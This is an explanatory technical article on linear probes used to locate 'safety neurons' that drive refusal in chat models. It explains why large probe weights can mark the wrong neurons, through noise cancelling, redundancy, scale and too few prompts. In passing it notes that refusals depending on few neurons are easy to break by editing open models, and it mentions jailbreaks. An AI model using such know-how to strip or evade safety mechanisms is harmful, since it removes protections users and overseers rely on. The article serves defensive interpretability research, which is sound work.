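# Linear probes for finding safety neurons in language models, and how they can pick the wrong ones

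## Background: neurons, refusal and linear probes

Companies train chat models to decline some requests, such as requests for help committing fraud. Several research groups have tried to find the parts of the network that produce these refusals, down to single "neurons". One common tool is the linear probe, a small classifier that learns to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using only the numbers the network's neurons compute while processing each prompt. The classifier learns one weight for each neuron, and researchers take the neurons with the largest weights to be the ones that produce refusals.

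The method needs little data. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) used 750 harmful and 750 harmless prompts. It is much less clear that the method finds the right neurons, because a neuron can respond to nearly every harmful prompt without contributing to the refusal.

### Inside a transformer layer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. In Llama 2 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, $d$ is 4,096. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 2 7B, and each layer adds two things to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $\ell$ computes

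$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}(h_\ell), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = \tilde{h}_\ell + \mathrm{FFN}(\tilde{h}_\ell).$$

The attention block, $\mathrm{Attn}$, moves information between tokens, so the vector at the end of a prompt depends on the words before it. The feed-forward block, $\mathrm{FFN}$, processes each token's vector separately. Layers only add to the vector, so researchers treat it as a running total and call it the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final token into a score for every possible next token. A refusal starts when the first token of an opening such as "I'm sorry" scores highest.

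Most current models use a gated feed-forward block:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = [\sigma(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot (xW_{\text{up}})]\,W_{\text{down}}.$$

The matrices $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ each map the input vector $x$ to a longer vector, with 11,008 entries in Llama 2 7B. The function $\sigma$, usually SiLU, acts on each entry of the gate vector. SiLU maps $z$ to $z/(1+e^{-z})$, so large positive numbers pass almost unchanged and large negative ones come out near zero. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two long vectors entry by entry. $W_{\text{down}}$ maps the result back to 4,096 entries, which the layer adds to the residual stream. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) proposed this design along with several similar ones. PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen later adopted it, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

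A channel is one position in the long vectors. If a channel's gate entry is 2 and its up entry is −3, SiLU turns the 2 into about 1.76, and the product is about −5.3. The layer then adds −5.3 times that channel's row of $W_{\text{down}}$ to the residual stream. If the gate entry is −4 instead, SiLU gives about −0.07 and the product is about 0.2, so the channel contributes almost nothing even though its up entry has not changed.

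### Which of these numbers is a neuron?

Usage varies, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, point out that the word can refer to one dimension of any activation. The candidates are:

- a gate channel, one entry of $xW_{\text{gate}}$
- an up channel, one entry of $xW_{\text{up}}$
- a product channel, one entry of the vector that $W_{\text{down}}$ receives
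- one coordinate of the residual stream
- one entry of an attention block's output.

In all of these, a neuron is one numbered channel of a layer's activations, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input and token. But a feed-forward block has gate, up and product channels, so "channel 700 of layer 12" could mean any of three numbers. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) record the gate and up channels and search each set separately. Chen and colleagues use the product channels, partly because each one has its own row of $W_{\text{down}}$, which fixes what the neuron adds to the residual stream whenever it is active.

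Some evidence suggests that the choice matters. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that could reproduce Llama 3.1 8B's choice between singular and plural verbs. The set was about 100 times smaller with product channels than with the outputs of the feed-forward block, which contain the same information after $W_{\text{down}}$ has mixed it. They attribute this to $\sigma$ acting on each channel separately, which encourages the model to align meaningful quantities with single channels. The residual stream has no comparable reason to favour particular coordinates. Rotating every residual vector and counter-rotating the matrices on either side would give the same model in different coordinates, apart from normalisation details. However, the experiment tested only grammar, and refusal may not be captured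 by so few channels.

Some papers use "neuron" to mean weights, the model's fixed parameters, rather than activations. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for a single entry of a weight matrix. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a whole row or column, in both attention and feed-forward blocks.

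This makes the reported percentages hard to compare, even within the Llama 2 family. Chen and colleagues report safety neurons as 5.7% of the product channels, Wei and colleagues report about 3% of weights, and Zhao and colleagues report less than 1% of parameters. In the 7B chat model, Zhao and colleagues find 77% of their safety neurons in attention, which a search confined to feed-forward channels would miss.

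### Refusal as trained behaviour

Pretraining, the first training stage, teaches a model to continue text and very little else. When Zhao and colleagues put harmful requests directly to three models that had only been pretrained, the models complied with 97 to 100% of them. Developers add refusal afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on example conversations, some of which show it declining. In preference training, they use better and worse answers to the same request to train the model towards the better ones, either through a separate reward model (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or directly (direct preference optimisation).

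Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured how much of refusal is new at this later stage, using OLMo-3, a model whose makers publish snapshots from throughout its training. The measurement starts from a "refusal direction", which is the average activation on requests the model refuses minus the average on requests it answers. The same contrast in the pretrained model gives a precursor direction. The cosine between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.155, about twice what a matched chance comparison gives. The pretrained model therefore has only a faint precursor.

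The directions that encode moral content, by contrast, had settled by the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning rotated them once, leaving a cosine similarity of 0.757 with their earlier position. The model therefore seems to learn what is wrong during pretraining and to learn to refuse during later training.

People want to find the neurons behind refusal for three practical reasons. The first is that if refusal depends on few neurons, a developer can strengthen it by training only those. Behrouzi and colleagues did this on ten text models and cut the average attack success rate (the share of harmful test requests that get an unsafe answer under a given attack) from 44.5% to 1.1%. They trained an average of 0.4 million parameters per model, compared with 7.6 billion for full fine-tuning.

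Another reason to find safety neurons is to protect a model's refusals, which training on an unrelated task can erode. Zhao and colleagues strengthened only the safety neurons that the model does not also use for general abilities. After subsequent training on mathematics problems, Llama 2 7B Chat had a harmfulness score of 26.0, compared with 41.0 without this precaution. SafeNeuron, another 2026 method, identifies safety neurons and freezes them during preference training, so that the remaining parameters have to learn to refuse as well.

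The last reason is to make the neurons dispensable. Anyone who downloads an open model can edit it, and a refusal that depends on a few neurons is easy to break. Gao et al. and Ying et al. therefore set the neurons on their lists to zero during part of training and still require the model to refuse, which pushes the rest of the network to learn to refuse too.

These uses all start from a list of neurons. A selector is any rule that scores neurons and returns such a list. Zhao and colleagues' selector removes neurons and measures how much the model's internal state changes. The selectors in NeST, Mask2Shield and NeuronGuard use a probe.

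### Logistic regression with two neurons

The probe is nearly always a logistic regression. Imagine a layer with only two neurons, A and B, and write $a_A$ and $a_B$ for their activations on a prompt. The probe computes a weighted sum and squeezes it into a probability:

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = w_A a_A + w_B a_B + b.$$

Suppose fitting gives $w_A = 2$, $w_B = -1$ and $b = -1$. A request for help with a fraud produces activations of 1.5 and 0.5, so $s = 3 - 0.5 - 1 = 1.5$ and the probability of harm is 0.82 according to the probe. A question about pasta produces 0.2 and 1.0, so $s = -1.6$ and the probability is 0.17. The probe classifies a prompt as harmful when $s$ is above zero, which here means when $2a_A - a_B$ exceeds 1. The boundary is a straight line on a plot of the two activations, which is why the probe is called "linear".

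Fitting the probe means choosing $w_A$, $w_B$ and $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each prompt is minus the logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. For the fraud prompt, the penalty is $-\ln 0.82 \approx 0.20$. If the probe had given the correct label a probability of only 0.17, the penalty would have been about 1.8. An optimiser adjusts the three parameters until the average penalty stops falling. The language model supplies the activations and is not changed during fitting.

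A's weight of 2 means that if its activation rises by one unit while B's stays the same, the odds of "harmful" multiply by $e^{2}$, about 7.4. When a neuron's activation rises, a positive weight moves the probe's prediction towards "harmful" and a negative weight moves it towards "harmless". Real layers have thousands of neurons, and the selectors differ in how they use the weights to choose a short list of neurons.

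### From grammar to refusal

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method in language research to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Others soon applied it to sentence vectors and the hidden states of translation systems, and computer-vision researchers proposed the same idea at about that time. These researchers were mostly interested in the probe's accuracy. If a classifier could recover a word's part of speech from a layer, they concluded that the layer contained that information. In 2024, Wei and colleagues applied this approach to safety. In one of several selection methods they compared, they fitted a probe to each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention block) and treated the heads with the most accurate probes as safety-critical.

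When one probe covers a whole layer, its accuracy can't be used to score individual neurons, so later work used the probe's weight on each neuron instead. A 2025 study of attacks on aligned models was the first to do this for refusal. Defensive work followed in 2026 with NeST, Mask2Shield and NeuronGuard. NeuronGuard refits its probes as the model trains.

### Predicting harm, predicting refusal, causing refusal

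Someone who calls a neuron "safety-related" could be making any of three claims:

1. Its activity predicts that the prompt is harmful. Checking this takes prompts with labels.
2. Its activity predicts that the model will refuse. Checking this takes a record of what the model actually answered.
3. Its activity helps cause the refusal. Checking this takes an intervention, such as ablation (setting the activation to zero or to a typical value) or activation patching (replacing it with the value from another input or another model).

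On ordinary prompts the three occur together, because a well-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. They separate in unusual cases. For example, a history student's question about poison gas in the First World War may activate a neuron that responds to weapons vocabulary, but the model still answers. A jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, can get an answer to a plainly harmful request.

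Work on directions in the residual stream suggests that models' representations of harm and refusal are partly separate. In the multilingual model that *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines, refused and answered prompts differ only modestly along the harm direction, and most clearly at layer 9. The change that accompanies refusal is nearly perpendicular to that direction at every layer, with cosines of at most 0.10, and is far larger in the late layers. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation in Llama 3.1 8B, with the two directions furthest apart late in the network, and concludes that an input can activate one without the other.

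However, they are not independent. When Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between matched requests in OLMo-3, refusal responded to a harm signal. All of these results concern directions spread over many coordinates, so they make it likely, but don't prove, that single neurons divide in the same way.

More generally, a neuron's usefulness to a probe can differ from its effect on the model's output, because the model never uses the probe. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where one property was the same in every example, and so was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to read that property from the models' activations. The reverse can also happen, at least in principle. A neuron could have the same activation on every prompt, and later layers could depend on that activation to produce any refusal. Ablating the neuron would stop the refusals,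 but a probe would have little use for it because its activation doesn't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

A "safety neuron", properly speaking, is a neuron whose activity helps cause the model to refuse harmful requests. A selected neuron is one that a selector has returned, whether or not it matters for refusal. The literature often treats the two as the same. Gao and colleagues argue that a neuron with a large positive weight predicts harmful prompts well, and is therefore "a primary carrier of safety-relevant information". Fitting a probe can at most support the claim that the neuron predicts harmful prompts, and doesn't justify the inference they draw from it.

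## How a probe produces a list of neurons

Probe-based methods for selecting neurons all follow much the same steps. The researcher runs labelled prompts through the model, records the neurons' activations, reduces each prompt to one number per neuron, fits a probe to these numbers and keeps the neurons with extreme scores. The methods differ in how they carry out these steps, and each step discards some information that could matter for finding safety neurons.

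### Collecting prompts and activations

Behrouzi and colleagues take harmful prompts from three public collections and an equal number of harmless ones from Natural Reasoning, a set of reasoning questions. Harmful prompts are labeled 1 and harmless prompts 0. Ying and colleagues use 500 prompts of each kind. Gao and colleagues draw both kinds from one collection, BeaverTails.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that accept images as well as text. Its text experiments start with 900 harmful and 900 safe prompts, then use only the harmful prompts that the model refused and the safe prompts that it answered.

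The model then processes each prompt once while software hooks copy the activations. In NeST, the hooks are on two matrix multiplications, $xW_{\text{gate}}$ and $xW_{\text{up}}$, called projections, so they copy the gate entry before SiLU acts on it. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 channels in each projection, so the two projections produce 917,504 numbers per token. Li and colleagues also record the outputs of the attention blocks and start from roughly a million candidate neurons per model.

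### Reducing a prompt to one number per neuron

A 30-token prompt gives 30 activations for each neuron, but the probe needs a single number. NeST and Mask2Shield take the largest:

$$\tilde{h}_{\ell,i}(x) = \max_{t}\, h_{\ell,t,i}(x),$$

where $h_{\ell,t,i}(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in layer $\ell$ at token $t$ of prompt $x$. Behrouzi and colleagues argue that harmful intent may show at only a few tokens, and that averaging would dilute it. If a neuron reaches 4.0 on one token and stays at 0.1 on the other 29, its average is only 0.23, while its maximum is 4.0.

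However, the maximum doesn't show when or how often the neuron fired. A neuron that reaches 4.0 on the word "poison" early in the prompt gets the same number as one that reaches 4.0 on the last token, just before the reply begins. This difference matters for refusal because the model chooses the first word of its reply from the last token's vector. A neuron that fires on an earlier token can influence that choice only if attention in a later layer carries its output forward.

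Taking the maximum also misses large negative activations. If an up channel usually stays near 0.3 but drops to −6 on a harmful word, the selector records 0.3. Large negative values are not rare, at least in product channels. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that activations in these channels cluster at zero, with heavy tails on both sides.

The sign of an up channel's activations is arbitrary. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes how multiplying an up channel by a constant and dividing its row of $W_{\text{down}}$ by the same constant leaves the block's output unchanged. If the constant is −1, the plunge to −6 becomes a spike to 6, and the recorded maximum rises from 0.3 to 6. Two models that give identical answers to every prompt could therefore produce different lists of neurons. The sign of a gate channel can't be flipped this way, because SiLU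 treats positive and negative inputs differently.

Prompt length is another complication, because a longer prompt gives each neuron more chances to reach a high value. If activations were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected maximum would be about 1.9 over 20 tokens and 2.7 over 200. So if the harmless prompts tend to be longer than the harmful ones, as could easily happen when they come from different sources, almost every neuron carries some information about the label through length alone.

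Li and colleagues avoid some of these problems by measuring each neuron's activation at the last token of the input, where it can depend on the whole prompt. But they miss any neuron that fires only on an earlier token, even if later layers use its output.

Evidence on which choice is better comes mostly from work on detecting content, not on selecting neurons. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measured how well a direction in a model's hidden states picks out harmful prompts. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reading the last token scored 86.3 out of 100, averaging over all tokens scored 84.1, and reading the first token scored 80.6. The order was the same on two other models. The paper didn't compare these with taking the maximum over tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) did include the maximum when detecting environmental, social and governance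 content in text. The last token worked best for the environmental task, and the maximum for the other two. There are many more options, and *PoolBench* (2026) evaluates 19 of them.

Text added to the end of a prompt can dilute the signal at the last token. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* appended 200 harmless tokens to jailbreak prompts, and the last-token score fell from 86.3 to 81.5. A maximum over tokens should be less affected, because tokens in these models attend only to earlier tokens, so added text doesn't change the activations before it.

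Gao and colleagues omit the token index from their formulas to simplify the notation, so anyone reimplementing NeuronGuard from the formulas would have to choose a rule for handling token positions.

### Recording one factor of a product

The feed-forward block multiplies each gate activation by an up activation. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) therefore treats the pair as a single neuron with two sets of input weights and one set of output weights. NeST and Mask2Shield treat them as two neurons and fit separate probes, so the probe that scores an up channel doesn't take as input the gate activation, which controls whether the channel's value gets through.

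Taking maxima first makes this worse, because the two maxima can come from different tokens. Consider a channel with these values on two tokens of a prompt:

| | Gate entry | Up entry | Product after SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 9 | −5 | 4 | about −0.13 |

If the values at the other tokens are smaller, the selector records 3 for the gate channel and 4 for the up channel, so both look strongly active even though the neuron added almost nothing to the residual stream at either token.

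Recording the factors separately is useful because NeST later trains individual columns of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and each column corresponds to one gate or up channel. For ablation, though, the separation is misleading. SiLU maps zero to zero, so setting either the gate entry or the up entry to zero removes the neuron's entire output, even if only one of them was selected.

*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) instead scores each neuron by how far the vector it adds to the residual stream points along a refusal direction, so the score reflects both the gate and the up entry. This is still not a causal test, because later layers may not use what the neuron adds, or may cancel it.

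### Fitting the probes

For each layer and projection, NeST fits a logistic regression to the pooled activations:

$$p_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-b_\ell - \sum_i w_{\ell,i}\,\tilde{h}_{\ell,i}(x)\right)}.$$

This is the same calculation as with neurons A and B, but each of the thousands of channels has its own weight $w_{\ell,i}$. A 32-layer model needs 64 of these probes. Mask2Shield uses the same arrangement and trains each probe for 5,000 epochs (passes through its prompts).

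The probe's final weights depend partly on the number of training epochs. With 1,000 prompts and 14,336 channels, some set of weights will almost always classify every training prompt correctly. Once the probe has found such a set, doubling all the weights makes it more confident in the same correct answers and lowers the penalty further. The penalty can always be lowered this way, so the weights keep changing until training stops.

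Li and colleagues instead add an $\ell_2$ penalty, which discourages large weights and gives the fit a definite optimum. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), which uses probes to detect unsafe responses, trains its simplest probes for up to 200 epochs and keeps the version that performs best on separate validation examples. It also puts all the activations on a common scale before fitting. The formulas for NeST and Mask2Shield don't include this scaling, and both methods standardise only the weights, after the fit.

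### Scoring the weights and cutting the list

NeST converts each weight into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average weight in its layer. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the rule is

$$z_{\ell,i} = \frac{w_{\ell,i} - \mu_\ell}{s_\ell}, \qquad S_\ell = \{\, i : z_{\ell,i} > 3 \ \text{and}\ w_{\ell,i} > 0 \,\},$$

where $\mu_\ell$ and $s_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of the weights, and $S_\ell$ is the list. The threshold of 3 is the default, and Behrouzi and colleagues also try 2 and 4.

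Suppose the weights in one projection have a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.020:

- A channel with a weight of 0.075 has a z-score of 3.7 and goes on the list.
- A channel with a weight of 0.050 has a z-score of 2.45 and does not.
- A channel with a weight of −0.080 has a z-score of −4.05. The rule drops it, even though its weight is the largest of the three in absolute size.

Ying and colleagues write the rule for Mask2Shield as $|z| > 3$ and $w > 0$. This selects more neurons than the other rule only when a positive weight lies more than three standard deviations below the mean. That rarely happens, because the mean itself would have to be more than three standard deviations above zero.

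Both rules exclude neurons that stop firing on harmful prompts. Suppose a neuron fires on ordinary questions and pushes the model towards openings like "Sure". If it stops firing when a request is harmful, a refusal becomes more likely. Because its activity predicts "harmless", the probe would tend to give it a negative weight, and neither rule would list it. It is not a safety neuron in the strict sense, since it helps the refusal by being inactive, but a full account of how the model refuses would have to include it.

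NeuronGuard's rule is simpler. Gao and colleagues rank the neurons in each layer by weight and take the top fraction $\rho$, which they set to 5%. If the weights followed a normal distribution, this would be the same as requiring a z-score above about 1.64, so the rule is much more lenient than NeST's. In a layer with 14,336 neurons it returns about 717.

For their theoretical guarantee, however, Gao and colleagues instead define the true safety neurons as those whose average activation is higher on harmful prompts than on harmless ones by more than a fixed margin. A neuron can meet this definition without having a large probe weight, or have a large weight without meeting the definition. The definition also doesn't depend on refusal, so even a selector that found exactly these neurons might return ones that have no effect on whether the model refuses.

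Li and colleagues use such a difference in averages directly. Their score for neuron $n$ is

$$\text{score}_n = \operatorname{sign}(w_n)\,|d_n|, \qquad d_n = (m_n^{+} - m_n^{-})/r_n.$$

Here $m_n^{+}$ and $m_n^{-}$ are the neuron's average activations on the harmful and the safe prompts, using only the 20% of prompts that the researchers held out from fitting. The denominator $r_n$ is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. If the averages are 1.2 and 0.4 and the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3, $r_n$ is about 0.41 and $d_n$ is about 1.9. The quantity $d_n$ is Cohen's $d$, a measure of effect size.

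The probe contributes only the sign of its weight to this score, not the size. Li and colleagues then standardise the scores within each layer and keep every neuron with $|z| > 3$. As long as the average score is close to zero, flipping the sign of a neuron's score would rarely change whether it passes. The selection therefore depends almost entirely on how differently each neuron, taken individually, behaves on the two groups. The selected neurons are candidates for a causal test that follows.

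### How many neurons would chance select?

A cut at three standard deviations sounds strict, but a layer has a great many neurons. Suppose that the probe's weights were pure noise, drawn at random from a normal distribution. A fraction of 0.00135 of such a distribution lies more than three standard deviations above the mean, so a projection with 14,336 channels would yield

$$14{,}336 \times 0.00135 \approx 19$$

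selected neurons. Over 32 layers with two projections each, the list would contain about 1,240 neurons, and none of them would mean anything. With a threshold of 2, noise would give about 326 per projection, and with a threshold of 4, about one for every two projections.

Ying and colleagues report the sizes of three of their neuron lists. The sizes of NeST's lists can be calculated from an experiment in which Behrouzi and colleagues gave each selected neuron its own trainable vector. In Qwen2.5 7B, each vector had 3,584 entries and the total was 5.7 million, which implies about 1,590 neurons. The table compares the sizes of some of these lists with the number of neurons that normally distributed noise would produce, given each model's published dimensions.

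| Model | Selector | Channels searched | Expected from noise | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Ying and colleagues | 501,760 | 677 | 2,548 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Ying and colleagues | 792,576 | 1,070 | 3,926 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ying and colleagues | 458,752 | 619 | 3,210 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Behrouzi and colleagues | 458,752 | 619 | about 1,370 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Behrouzi and colleagues | 1,060,864 | 1,432 | about 1,590 |
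| Qwen3 14B | Behrouzi and colleagues | 1,392,640 | 1,880 | about 1,680 |
| Gemma 7B | Behrouzi and colleagues | 1,376,256 | 1,858 | about 1,170 |

Mask2Shield's lists are roughly four to five times as long as noise alone would produce. NeST's lists range from about twice the length expected from noise to well below it. The two methods apply practically the same cutoff to Llama 3.2 3B, yet one list is more than twice as long as the other, presumably because the methods use different prompts and train their probes differently.

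The comparison shows that the length of a list is not evidence that its neurons matter. It does not show that most of NeST's neurons are noise or that most of Mask2Shield's are real, because the calculation treats a fitted probe's weights as independent draws from a normal distribution, and they are not. For instance, channels with large activations receive large updates during fitting, so even a probe trained on meaningless labels could end up with more extreme weights than the calculation predicts.

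In the vision-language study, Li and colleagues report that their cut leaves between 1,800 and 2,300 candidate neurons per model, a reduction of about 400-fold. A two-sided cut at three standard deviations would reduce normally distributed noise by a similar factor, about 370-fold.

A z-score measures a weight only relative to the other weights in its layer. If every weight in a layer shrank to a thousandth of its size, the z-scores and the list of neurons would stay the same. The rule would therefore return neurons even from a layer whose probe barely separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, if a few weights stood out from the rest.

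A z-score rule can also miss signals that are spread across many neurons. At most 10% of a set of numbers can lie more than three standard deviations above their mean, so NeST can never select more than a tenth of a projection's channels, however many of them matter. If half the weights were +1 and half were −1, every z-score would be +1 or −1 and the list would be empty. The method is therefore a poor way to find out whether refusal depends on few neurons or many, because the rule always produces a short list.

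NeuronGuard's rule fixes the length of the list outright. It returns 5% of every layer, whether the layer contains no safety neurons or thousands.

*Tripwire* (2026) makes the related criticism that probe-based selection does not control the fraction of falsely selected neurons. One remedy that takes fairly little compute would be to shuffle the labels at random, refit the probes and count how many neurons pass the same cutoff. Repeating this many times would show how many neurons the procedure selects by chance, without assuming a normal distribution. This would work for the z-score rules but not for a top-5% rule, which selects the same number of neurons for any labels. For that rule, one would have to compare the sizes of the weights or check the probe's accuracy on prompts it was not trained on.

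## Why a large probe weight need not mark an important neuron

A probe's weights can be far from random and still pick out the wrong neurons. A weight measures how the probe's prediction changes when one neuron's activation rises and all the others stay the same. The others rarely do stay the same, because all the neurons in a layer receive the same input vector and many of their activations rise and fall together. A neuron's weight therefore depends on which other neurons the probe can use, as well as on how the neuron responds to harmful prompts.

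Brain researchers ran into this problem earlier. They train linear classifiers on recordings from many electrodes or scanner locations, and they have often taken large weights to mark the brain regions involved in a task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that large weights can fall on uninvolved regions and miss involved ones. They warn that a surgeon who used classifier weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

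Small examples with made-up neurons show how an unimportant neuron can get a large probe weight. In each example, the label $s$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one, and half the prompts are harmful. The noise terms average zero and are independent of the label.

### A neuron that only cancels noise

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = -n,$$

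where $n$ measures how formally the prompt is written. Neuron 1 responds to harm and to formality. Neuron 2 responds only to informality, so its activation on its own gives no clue whether a prompt is harmful. But $x_1 + x_2 = s$, so a probe with weights $(1, 1)$ removes the formality and classifies every prompt correctly. If formality varies widely enough, only equal weights can do this. A selector that ranks neurons by weight would then put the two neurons level.

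A neuron that is uncorrelated with the label can even get a larger weight than one that is correlated with it. Haufe and colleagues constructed two channels for which the best possible classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The first channel's correlation with the label was 0.83, and the second's was 0.04, which differs from zero only because of sampling error. The weighted combination of the two had a correlation of 0.92.

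Their remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations. The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their deviations from their own means. If $n$ has variance $v$, the calculation for the formality example is

$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 1+v & -v \\ -v & v \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The corrected value for neuron 2 is zero, whatever the size of $v$. Each entry of $\Sigma w$ is the covariance between one neuron and the probe's score, which is the weighted sum that the probe computes. The corrected value therefore measures how much a neuron varies with the score, rather than how much the probe multiplies it by. Haufe and colleagues call the corrected values an activation pattern. They prove that, up to a scaling factor, it is the only pattern that splits the activations into a part proportional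 to the score and a remainder uncorrelated with the score.

They also tested the correction on simulated recordings from 64 channels arranged in a square. The signal appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the upper-left and upper-right corners. Over 100 simulated datasets, they measured how closely each method's output matched the signal's true pattern, with 1 for a perfect match:

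| Method | Match with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which sets many weights to zero | 0.65 |
| Weights with an $\ell_2$ penalty | 0.76 |
| Any of these after the covariance correction | 0.96 to 0.99 |

All the classifiers put large weights on the upper-right corner, where there was no signal. These weights varied very little between datasets, so repeating the experiment would not have exposed the mistake. The penalties improved the match but did not remove the mistake.

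The correction depends on the probe's score, so if the score partly tracks something other than harm, the resulting pattern will too. Haufe and colleagues suggest checking the classifier's accuracy on new data before interpreting the pattern.

More importantly for safety neurons, the pattern shows where the signal is but not how the model uses it. Suppose a later layer adds $x_1$ and $x_2$, as the probe does, and the model refuses when the sum is positive. Ablating neuron 2 would put formality back into the sum, so the model might stop refusing some informal harmful requests. Neuron 2 would then be a safety neuron in the causal sense, although its corrected value is zero. Only an intervention could show whether a later layer does this.

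### Neurons that share the credit

Noise cancelling gives weight to a neuron that carries no signal. Redundancy takes weight away from neurons that carry a lot of it.

Suppose five neurons have identical activations, $s + n$, where $n$ is noise with variance 1. A sixth neuron has activation $s + m$, where $m$ is independent noise with variance 4. If both kinds of noise are normally distributed, the best weight for each independent source of information is proportional to one divided by its noise variance. The five copies together should therefore get a weight of 1, and the sixth neuron should get 0.25.

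Every way of dividing the total weight of 1 among the five copies gives the same predictions, so the data cannot determine the split. A small $\ell_2$ penalty favours an equal split, since five weights of 0.2 have the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent from equal starting weights also gives an equal split. Each copy then has a weight of 0.2, and the sixth neuron ranks above all five.

This ranking is backwards if the aim is to find the neurons that best distinguish harmful prompts. Each copy alone would classify 84% of prompts correctly, compared with 69% for the sixth neuron. With 50 copies, each would have a weight of 0.02 and probably fall below any cutoff.

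An $\ell_1$ penalty doesn't solve the problem. It penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is the same however the total is divided among the copies, so a fit could put all the weight on one copy and none on the other four.

Redundancy is a particular concern for NeuronGuard because its training is meant to spread refusal over more neurons. If the new neurons behave much like the old ones, the probe will divide its weight among more of them. Gao and colleagues' theoretical guarantee assumes that the probe selects a large enough fraction of their "true" safety neurons (the coverage ratio). They define a true safety neuron by the difference in its average activation, so all five copies could meet the definition and still fall outside the probe's top 5%.

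### Neurons on different scales

A weight also depends on the units of the activation it multiplies. Suppose two neurons are equally informative, with independent noise of variance 1, but the second neuron's activations are ten times smaller:

$$x_1 = s + n_1, \qquad x_2 = 0.1\,(s + n_2).$$

With plenty of prompts, the probe learns to use both neurons equally. To do so, it must give the second neuron a weight ten times as large, because that neuron's activations are smaller. A selector that ranks neurons by weight would then place the second neuron far above the first.

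With more neurons than prompts, the bias can reverse and favor neurons with large activations. Many sets of weights then fit the data, and a common choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares, known as the minimum-norm solution. Suppose two neurons have activations of 1 and 0.1 on a single harmful prompt, and the probe must give that prompt a score of 1. The weights must satisfy $w_1 + 0.1\,w_2 = 1$, and the minimum-norm solution is about $(0.99, 0.10)$, so the neuron with the smaller activation gets about a tenth of the other's weight. This happens because a neuron with large activations can change the score with only a small weight, so the minimum-norm solution relies mostly on it.

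The same neuron could therefore rank near the top or near the bottom depending on how many prompts the researcher collected.

The z-scores in NeST and Mask2Shield don't correct this. They account for differences in scale between layers, as Behrouzi and colleagues explain, but don't change the order of the neurons within a layer.

Standardising the activations before the fit, by subtracting each neuron's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, removes the dependence on units. The two neurons above would then have the same distribution and get the same weight, apart from chance differences between samples. Standardising would also remove the effect of the arbitrary scale of up channels. Without it, a tenfold rescaling that leaves the model's answers unchanged can change a channel's probe weight by a factor of about ten.

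Standardising has the drawback of putting a neuron that barely varies on the same scale as one that varies a lot. It also does not solve the noise-cancelling and shared-credit problems.

### More neurons than prompts

Take 1,500 prompts, the number NeuronGuard uses, and a layer with 14,336 channels, as in Llama 3.1 8B. Suppose the probe should give every harmful prompt a score of exactly 1 and every harmless prompt a score of exactly −1. Each prompt supplies one equation:

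$$\sum_{i=1}^{14{,}336} w_i x_i + b = \pm 1.$$

That makes 1,500 equations with 14,337 unknowns. Unless some prompts' activations are exact combinations of others, the solutions form a 12,837-dimensional space. For almost any neuron, one could set its weight to zero, or to 100, and adjust the other weights so that every training prompt kept the same score. The paper on *Tripwire* calls such weights "not identifiable", meaning the data do not determine them.

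The same count applies to any labels, including random ones, so perfect accuracy on the training prompts is very little evidence that a probe has learned something general. Only its accuracy on new prompts can test that. Even high accuracy on new prompts wouldn't determine the individual weights, because many different sets of weights could be about equally accurate.

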